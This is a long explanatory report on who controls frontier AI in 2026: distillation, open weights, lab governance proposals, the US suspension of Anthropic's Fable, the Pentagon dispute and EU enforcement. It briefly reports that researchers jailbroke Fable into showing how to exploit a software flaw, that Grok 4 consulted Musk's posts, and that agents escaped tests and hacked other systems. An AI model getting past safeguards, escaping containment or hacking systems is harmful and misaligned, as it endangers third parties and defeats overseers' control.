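The draft is much more lenient toward open weights than the reports from the summer suggested. But it would also make it easier for the government to tighten the rules later, because once developers have to apply before publishing a strong model, officials could start refusing some applications without building a new system.

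### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The agencies alleged that the companies had put huge numbers of questions to American models and trained their own models on the answers.

Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July. They are right in the sense that developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Americans object to companies distilling someone else's model without permission. This isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors.

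Mark Zuckerberg has also defended distillation. This fits his theory of a balance of power, because distillation makes it harder for one lab to keep an advantage. It also suits Meta, which has been trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The American labs are in a weak position to complain about copying, because they trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without permission. Still, a developer that spends heavily on research has a reasonable complaint if a competitor can get much of the result by paying for API access.

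An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up so much, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, since DeepSeek and others have published useful research of their own, though neither side has shown enough evidence to settle the question.

If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, American labs could slow them down by detecting it better, which would also slow the improvement of the open models that everyone else uses. The labs could also protect their strongest models by not selling access to them, since outsiders need to query a model to distil it. Distillation spreads power when labs sell access to a model, but it gives the leading labs a reason to keep the next one to themselves, which is the outcome Zuckerberg fears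 most.

### Whose power do Chinese open weights increase?

Users gain the most from a model that is already public. They can keep running it even if DeepSeek goes bankrupt, China changes its rules, or their government falls out with the United States.

Downloading the weights doesn't give users complete independence. Webster notes that Chinese developers train some political discipline into their models, and this stays in the weights. Most people will probably use the model as it comes, but users with enough skill can change it, as the American search company Perplexity did in 2025 when it retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided.

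The developers gain influence and attention but give up a lot of control. Other companies can earn money by hosting DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek still decides what to train next and whether to publish it, and that power belongs largely to Liang Wenfeng. Yicai reported in November that he still controlled the company after a large funding round involving 31 investors.

The Chinese state gains goodwill, and perhaps customers for Chinese cloud companies, when people abroad build on Chinese models. If those users come to depend on regular updates, the state could also pressure them by stopping new releases. *Red Lines* treats the models as a serious and growing threat to American security, partly because so many developers now release capable ones.

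But Beijing has less power over foreigners who have downloaded a model than over those who use a Chinese API, because it could order the API's provider to cut off a country or hand over data. The October draft would make developers apply before publishing the weights of a restricted model, but it leaves APIs outside the controls. If the rules change at all, they are therefore likely to push foreign users towards APIs.

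Chinese developers will probably keep publishing weights for most of their models, because the startups still need the attention and the government still seems to like the results. It is much less certain that they will release their strongest models. DeepSeek already has reasons to withhold them, Alibaba and ByteDance have kept some of theirs closed for years, and the government may soon have a licensing system that it could tighten. If developers withheld their strongest models, foreign users would keep the older ones they had already downloaded but would have to use a Chinese company's servers for anything better.

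## Where do Google, Microsoft, xAI and Safe Superintelligence stand?

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, which are small enough to run on a good personal computer, but keeps the much stronger Gemini models on its own servers. Chinese developers may end up dividing their models the same way. Microsoft says it wants to build a superintelligence with deliberate limits. Elon Musk started xAI partly to give Google a rival, and Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

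### Google's staged releases

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025. The largest version has 27 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Muse Spark Open. Researchers and small companies can keep and modify Gemma models, but these are no substitute for Gemini, so Google loses little by giving them away.

Google gave cyber defenders access to its Gemini 4 models first. On 30 September 2026 it showed Gemini 4 Argon to a few cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). AI Ultra subscribers would get Argon once Google thought it robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October, again for cyber defenders. On 10 November Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed an AI Ultra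 subscription, which costs at least $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

Defenders therefore had Carbon for about two weeks before paying customers did. Anthropic waited about two months between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable, and its partners still found flaws faster than people could repair them. Google may have better safeguards or a model that is worse at hacking, but two weeks is very little time for a power company to install fixes.

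Carbon is cheaper than its main rivals. Keverenge reports that Carbon's API prices were due to double on 1 December, to $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. That is still half what OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a personal agent working around the clock would cost about $180 a month with Carbon and $360 with Astra.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold slightly more than half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but doesn't control it. He and DeepMind's other founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, which ended the talks in 2021.

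### A watchdog for the labs

Early in 2025, Hassabis suggested an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory, with an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a body like the United Nations overseeing both. Countries would have done some of the most advanced research together, so no single company would necessarily have owned the result.

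Hassabis's July 2026 proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is more modest. He asks the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

1. The body sets benchmarks. Any developer whose model reaches them counts as a frontier lab, whatever country it comes from and whether or not it publishes its weights.
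2. Labs voluntarily hand over each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests work well, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis hopes that other countries will build shared standards on this foundation and that everyone will have access to AI's benefits. But a standards body would check whether Google's models were safe to release and leave Google in control of them, while a shared laboratory would have changed who owned the most advanced AI. His retreat from the laboratory proposal is understandable, because he thinks AGI is probably only a few years away and governments could easily spend that long arguing over the laboratory's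 location.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published a month earlier, describes a similar regulator in more detail. The regulator's board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and a government agency could veto its decisions. Auditors would check each lab every year, let it respond before they finished their report, and send the report to the regulator in confidence. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and details of security holes, but it would also keep the public from learning which labs had done badly.

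Tech Policy Press objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. Both plans also concentrate on what happens before a release, so if Google used a very capable model only to help build its successor, the 30-day review would never start. Hassabis mentions controls on self-improving systems and a possible slowdown, but gives no criteria for triggering either.

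Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a U.S.-led global AI watchdog to be working before the end of 2026 and described his talks with the Trump administration as very positive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By September, the plan no longer included a federal supervisor. The Information, as summarised in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), reported that the three companies now intend to launch the authority themselves by early 2027 because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

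The lack of a supervisor matters a great deal. American law requires nearly all stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker who dislikes its rulings can't simply leave. An AI company could presumably leave the proposed authority, which would be voluntary, and nobody has yet explained how that authority would enforce its rules. ARI, an American advocacy group, says all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside standard stopped them.

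In 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but in 2025 it removed the pledge in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 after the company signed a deal with the Pentagon. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Turner had taken his objections to Hassabis, who sent him to two policy staff, and that they gave him no answer before the deal was signed. Turner also disputed Hassabis's public claim that "nothing's changed" about DeepMind's principles. A company can have good reasons to work with an elected government's army, but Google changed its rule on its own, and an outside standards body would be more useful if it could prevent that.

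### Microsoft's limited superintelligence

Microsoft launched a superintelligence team in November 2025, after a new contract with OpenAI removed limits on what it could build, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, took charge of the team. He told Semafor that accelerating no matter what would be a "crazy suicide mission", and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the plan as putting human control ahead of maximum capability.

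In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues that people would have to keep a self-improving AI under control forever, and that every lab and government would have to take part. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring plan for this. He would therefore build systems that mostly specialise in one kind of problem, have little autonomy and are always subordinate to people.

Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. But MAI-DxO worked by coordinating general-purpose language models, and it got its best score with one from OpenAI. Suleyman also promises everyone a cheap AI companion that can teach, give advice and get things done, which sounds much like the personal agents that Zuckerberg and Altman want to provide. If a specialised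 medical system needs a general model, and the companion has to be general too, it's hard to see how much generality Microsoft would be leaving out.

Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster than his, and he wants companies and governments to coordinate. He also asks "who gets to judge" whether developers are putting humanity first, but doesn't propose anyone. Microsoft's shareholders elect its board with one vote per share. No founder controls the company as Zuckerberg controls Meta, and no nonprofit or trust has a special duty to stop it.

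This restraint has done Microsoft little harm so far. It publishes the weights of its small Phi models and offers its stronger models as a service, but the stronger models lag behind the competition, according to The Decoder. The most capable models it sells come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Suleyman's limits don't apply to those models.

#### Who should keep the value?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, worries more about what AI will do to businesses than about AI escaping human control. His essay of 14 June 2026, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", drew more than 28 million views on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*. He warned that a few models could absorb the expertise of whole industries and take nearly all the profit, and said that this would not be tolerated politically.

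When a law firm's lawyers correct an AI's draft contracts, their corrections contain much of what makes the firm good. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says that companies like this pay for the model and also hand over knowledge that could help its developer compete with them. He wants the firm to keep the corrections in a system of its own. He would judge its success by whether it can switch to another general model without losing what its system has learned, which is a sensible test.

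Nolan points out that Microsoft sells this kind of system. A firm that followed Nadella's advice could change its model whenever it liked, but it might find it much harder to leave Microsoft. Nadella's warning may still be right, and following his advice would spread some power from AI developers to the businesses that use their models. It would help the lawyers less, since the firm would own what it had learned from them.

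Nadella claims that society won't accept a few dominant models, and draws a comparison with globalisation, in which rich countries lost whole industries to outsourcing. Stratechery attacks this comparison because politicians did tolerate outsourcing, at least long enough for those industries to disappear. Nadella's claim is therefore more of a hope than a prediction.

### Musk's rival to Google

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk founded xAI partly because of the same worry about Google that had led him to help found OpenAI. When he announced xAI in 2023, Musk also said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. The first reason is a balance-of-power argument much like Zuckerberg's, while the second would apply equally if a single company had a monopoly on AI.

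xAI has published the weights of older models. It released Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, in March 2024, a few weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, under a licence that forbids people to use it to train other large models. xAI had launched Grok 4 the month before and kept it as a service. Musk said that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months. Even a company founded to break up control of AI has thus kept its newest models to itself, as Meta does.

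xAI can act against abuse by people who use its hosted models, but it can't watch people who run Grok-1 on their own machines. After widespread criticism of Grok for producing sexualised images of real people, including children, the company sued a user in July 2026. Nolan reports that xAI had suspended more than 52,000 accounts that year and sent over 73,000 reports to an American child protection centre, leading to at least 244 arrests.

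Musk has more personal control than almost anyone else in the industry. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for his posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. xAI explained that the model had been inferring what the company or Musk would think, and changed its instructions. Nobody seems to have planned this, but it shows how easily one owner's views could reach millions of people through a system they take to be neutral.

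Musk has called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, according to Kahn, and he backed the September call for a slowdown. It is unclear whether he would accept a standards body's verdict against Grok.

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, who had warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They hoped that selling nothing before then would spare them the commercial pressure that makes other labs hurry. In April 2025, when the company had no product, investors valued it at $32 billion.

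Safe Superintelligence (SSI) plans to develop a very powerful system in private, which by Zuckerberg's standards is close to the most dangerous plan possible. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI anyway. Sutskever refused, Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever became SSI's chief executive.

SSI's plan also conflicts with OpenAI's belief that people need experience with each system before the next one arrives. Sutskever has since moved some way towards that belief. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might change course, either because superintelligence was taking too long or because it was valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He said that even if SSI went straight for superintelligence, it would release it gradually. That interview is now a year old, and SSI publishes so little that it could change its plans without outsiders noticing.

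Sutskever also raised a good objection to giving everyone a personal superintelligence. An agent might earn its owner's living and argue for their interests in politics, then send a short report that the owner approves without understanding. People would then have power only formally, because their agents would be doing everything. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it. SSI hasn't said who would be allowed to use its superintelligence, or who besides its own leaders would decide that it was safe.

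### The companies that own the computers

Amazon matters more as a supplier than as a developer. It has published the weights of Ergo, which the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka ranked in December 2026 as the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the best closed ones. It has also invested in Anthropic and runs Claude for many of Anthropic's customers. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and everyone lost access to Fable as a result. According to Stratechery, Amazon appears to have reported the jailbreak that led to the order.

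The three largest cloud companies all have money in developers that compete with them.

| Cloud owner | Its own models | Other developers it has backed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini and Gemma | Anthropic, SSI |
| Microsoft | MAI and Phi | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Amazon | Nova and Ergo | Anthropic, with a planned investment in OpenAI |

Much of this money comes back to the cloud companies. When Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips, so it would still benefit if Claude beat Gemini. Open-weight models do little to change this, because most businesses that use a large one have to rent computers to run it. Nolan reports that open models made up 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company, and that Amazon's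 technology chief had seen customers moving to them.

Besides charging developers for computing, a cloud owner can decide whose model gets chips first when they are scarce. Microsoft also helped to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023 by offering Altman a job, although it had no vote on the board.

Developers have some protection against losing a cloud supplier. Anthropic rents from all three clouds, and OpenAI can now sell its models through any of them, so neither would disappear if one supplier cut it off. The clouds would also lose a lot of revenue by driving away such large customers. But a startup with a single supplier has much less bargaining power, and even Anthropic would struggle if all three refused to serve it at once. They are unlikely to do that by choice, but a government could order them to.

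## Can the US government or the EU overrule a developer on access?

A government can overrule a developer by restricting a model the company wants to sell or by demanding uses the company wants to forbid. The United States tried both with Anthropic in 2026. In February the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any legal purpose. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. The EU gained powers over frontier models in August and is only starting to use them.

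### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Its older models stayed available.

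The Commerce Department relied on its power to control exports, which it normally uses for technology such as advanced chips and military equipment. Under American law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that its clients' own software might pass a foreign employee's request to Fable without anyone noticing.

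Officials said they feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The letter gave no details, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and shown how to exploit one. Anthropic did not say who gave the report to the government. Stratechery thinks it was Amazon, whose motives are hard to guess because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

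Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If this is right, cutting off Fable did very little to protect people. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the public has seen little of the government's side. Officials also had to act before anyone had finished these tests, when the safeguards on a potentially very dangerous model had been in public use for three days. A short pause was defensible, but an order that gave the company no reasons it could respond to is harder to defend.

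The government let the models return in stages.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | A set of American organisations, with wider access to follow after more talks with the government |

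Mythos came back first, although it has fewer safeguards and the reported jailbreak was of Fable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the first recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own choice of partners had been much more international. Officials apparently cared more about who used the model than how tightly Anthropic had restricted it.

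#### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company made several promises when the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

- Officials will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
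- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic had been working with the government on tests for nearly two years, so some of its promises extended existing work. It also wants binding rules for the whole industry. Still, the promises weren't entirely voluntary, because the company was negotiating with a government that could keep its best products off the market. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but an export order was much harder to resist.

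Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure. A shared scale would have made the disagreement with the government much clearer, though it wouldn't have forced the government to agree.

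### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

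Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because he thought Claude couldn't yet do it reliably. His objection to surveillance was that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can legally buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers. Analysts have time to study only some of it, but an AI system could combine it into profiles of nearly everyone in the country. Each step might be legal, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people much less than it seems to.

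The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic seems to have been offering flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an attack could hardly wait for a software company to respond, so Michael's dislike of the idea is understandable.

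On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. His formal letters followed a few days later.

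#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the first case, temporarily blocked the designation in March, and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

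Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found nothing to support the fear that Anthropic might sabotage its model. Once the Department has installed Claude, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it. Officials had also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". The National Security Agency began using Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

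Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Lin applied a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product and so deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Department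 had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

The judges read the law very broadly, though they were right that a customer with its own copy of a model still depends on the developer for the next one. Under their reading, almost any frontier developer could be a supply chain risk if the Department objected to a refusal, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, which have an interest in keeping control of their contract terms.

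Both rulings still stand. Together they seem to allow the Department to keep Claude out of its own systems but not to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

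#### The terms OpenAI accepted

Altman announced OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI (2026) said the deal had more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. This is true in some ways.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Many military and intelligence tasks, including offensive cyber operations | "All lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols |
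| Stated limits | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions |
| Where the model runs | On systems that the Department or its contractors use | In the cloud only |
| How the company enforces the limits | Through the contract, without seeing the Department's prompts | Through the contract, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and its own staff |

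OpenAI's limits are similar to Anthropic's, so it isn't obvious why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's and punished Anthropic for its own. One likely reason is that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits to existing law, which let the Pentagon say that no supplier had a veto. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so its limits should survive if the government weakens those laws. drew337494 quotes this assurance in *Perfectly Transparent* but isn't sure it would work.

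The Intercept (2026) complains that the public has no proof the limits will hold. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes some of the contract, but outsiders can't see what happens on classified systems, so they have to trust OpenAI's filters and employees, and the government's view of what the law allows.

In practice, OpenAI can interfere with the Pentagon's use of its model far more easily than Anthropic could. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but Lin found that Anthropic had no means of doing so once it had delivered the model. OpenAI runs filters that could block a request at any moment. Under the appeals court's reading, a future Secretary who disliked those filters might be able to designate OpenAI too, so OpenAI's limits may last only as long as the Department accepts them.

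### The EU's powers since August

The EU has set out its powers in a law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the main powers.

1. The Commission can evaluate a model. The Act lets it ask for documents first and then, if these aren't enough, for access to the model itself.
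2. It can restrict a model's access to the European market. In serious cases the Act also allows it to have a model withdrawn or recalled.
3. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Rich companies might be willing to pay that, but they would find it much harder to give up the whole European market. They can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

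The first big test may come soon. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month, because both companies' agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

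Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating this testing. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so their argument is weaker if the company was already selling the model when it escaped. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission might be unable to act when one breaks into a European company's computers, even though it could punish a developer for selling a dangerous model in Europe.

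The Commission moves much more slowly than the Commerce Department did. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and a formal investigation would begin about five months later. But the companies know which law applies and can answer the allegations before they lose access to the market, an opportunity the June order did not give Anthropic.

European law also can't make an American company sell to Europeans. The European Commission can reduce Europeans' access to American models, but it can't stop the US government from cutting that access off. When Fable became unavailable in June, a German hospital that relied on it could not have got it back by appealing to the Commission.

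### Which models can a government switch off?

The Commerce Department's order worked within hours because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people worldwide would have had three days to copy them. The government could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but it couldn't have deleted the ones already on computers in Berlin or São Paulo.

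The US government could still have made an open model harder to use by ordering American cloud companies to stop running it. But foreign cloud companies might not have obeyed, and people with the model on their own machines could probably have kept using it.

Anthropic could not remotely shut down the military's copies of Claude, and the Department gave itself 180 days to remove them. Anthropic's ordinary customers, however, had no protection from a sudden shutdown by the government.

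This makes the choice between hosted access and open weights harder than either side tends to admit. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, an immediate shutdown could have prevented serious attacks, and nobody could have shut down a model that people had already downloaded. But the same power let a few officials take a product away from hundreds of millions of people over a jailbreak that may have been trivial. Businesses that worry about this have good reason to keep an open model as a backup, even if it is less capable.

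### Who should have the last word?

The case for letting elected governments overrule AI companies is strong. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. A government can also consider harms to people who aren't a developer's customers. Even while protesting the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, applies the argument to the military. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he thinks Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because it is odd for a software company to have the power to forbid something Congress has allowed the army to do.

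The government had a good alternative, which was to buy from another company. Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch. Hegseth instead tried to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic. The argument for elected control supports his right to reject Anthropic's terms, but not to punish the company for offering them.

The case for giving a government the last word is stronger when it wants to stop a dangerous use than when it wants to add a new power. If officials wrongly suspend a model for 18 days, many people lose time and money, but they can get the model back. Officials who wrongly gain a system that can watch the whole population may use it against journalists and opponents, and voters may find it harder to remove them.

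The greater worry is executive discretion. In both American cases, a few officials decided quickly, and the public could not see most of their reasons. Anthropic eventually got a hearing over the designation, and a judge found that the government had retaliated against the company. Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated, so apparently no court decided whether that order was lawful. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling, if it survives, gives the Secretary what Anthropic calls "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

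A company might well give way before the government uses this power. Bove notes that Anthropic faced the risk of another shutdown as it planned to sell shares. A developer in that position might drop a limit on surveillance without the public ever learning that officials had asked it to.

Governments sometimes have to act before they can prove their case, so requiring a full trial before every suspension would be dangerous too. A law could let officials suspend a model at once but require them to give the developer written reasons within days and persuade a court before extending the suspension. Such a law would still have let the Commerce Department act on the Friday night in June, but the department would then have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than the weaker models that could do the same thing.

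Such a law would help people outside the United States less, because a court could uphold an order that cut off their access to the model.

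## Could one developer's lead turn into lasting control?

The US government could cut off Fable in an evening because Anthropic had no means of resisting. Some people fear that a developer with a big enough lead would have the means to resist, or would give them to a president or a general. Such a lead would have to last and be much larger than any that outsiders can measure today.

### How big are the gaps now?

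The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later and roughly tied it. Google was a little further back, with Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in an earlier *Epoch Brief*).

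Which model leads depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from valuable fields such as chip design and biology, but did badly at software engineering. Neither of the leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, is close to running an organisation. Hong (2026) gave both models real tasks from Epoch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

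Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score. By this measure, the best open model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

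Open models may be more than three months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't easily train for.

In cybersecurity, the best open model scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has started growing again.

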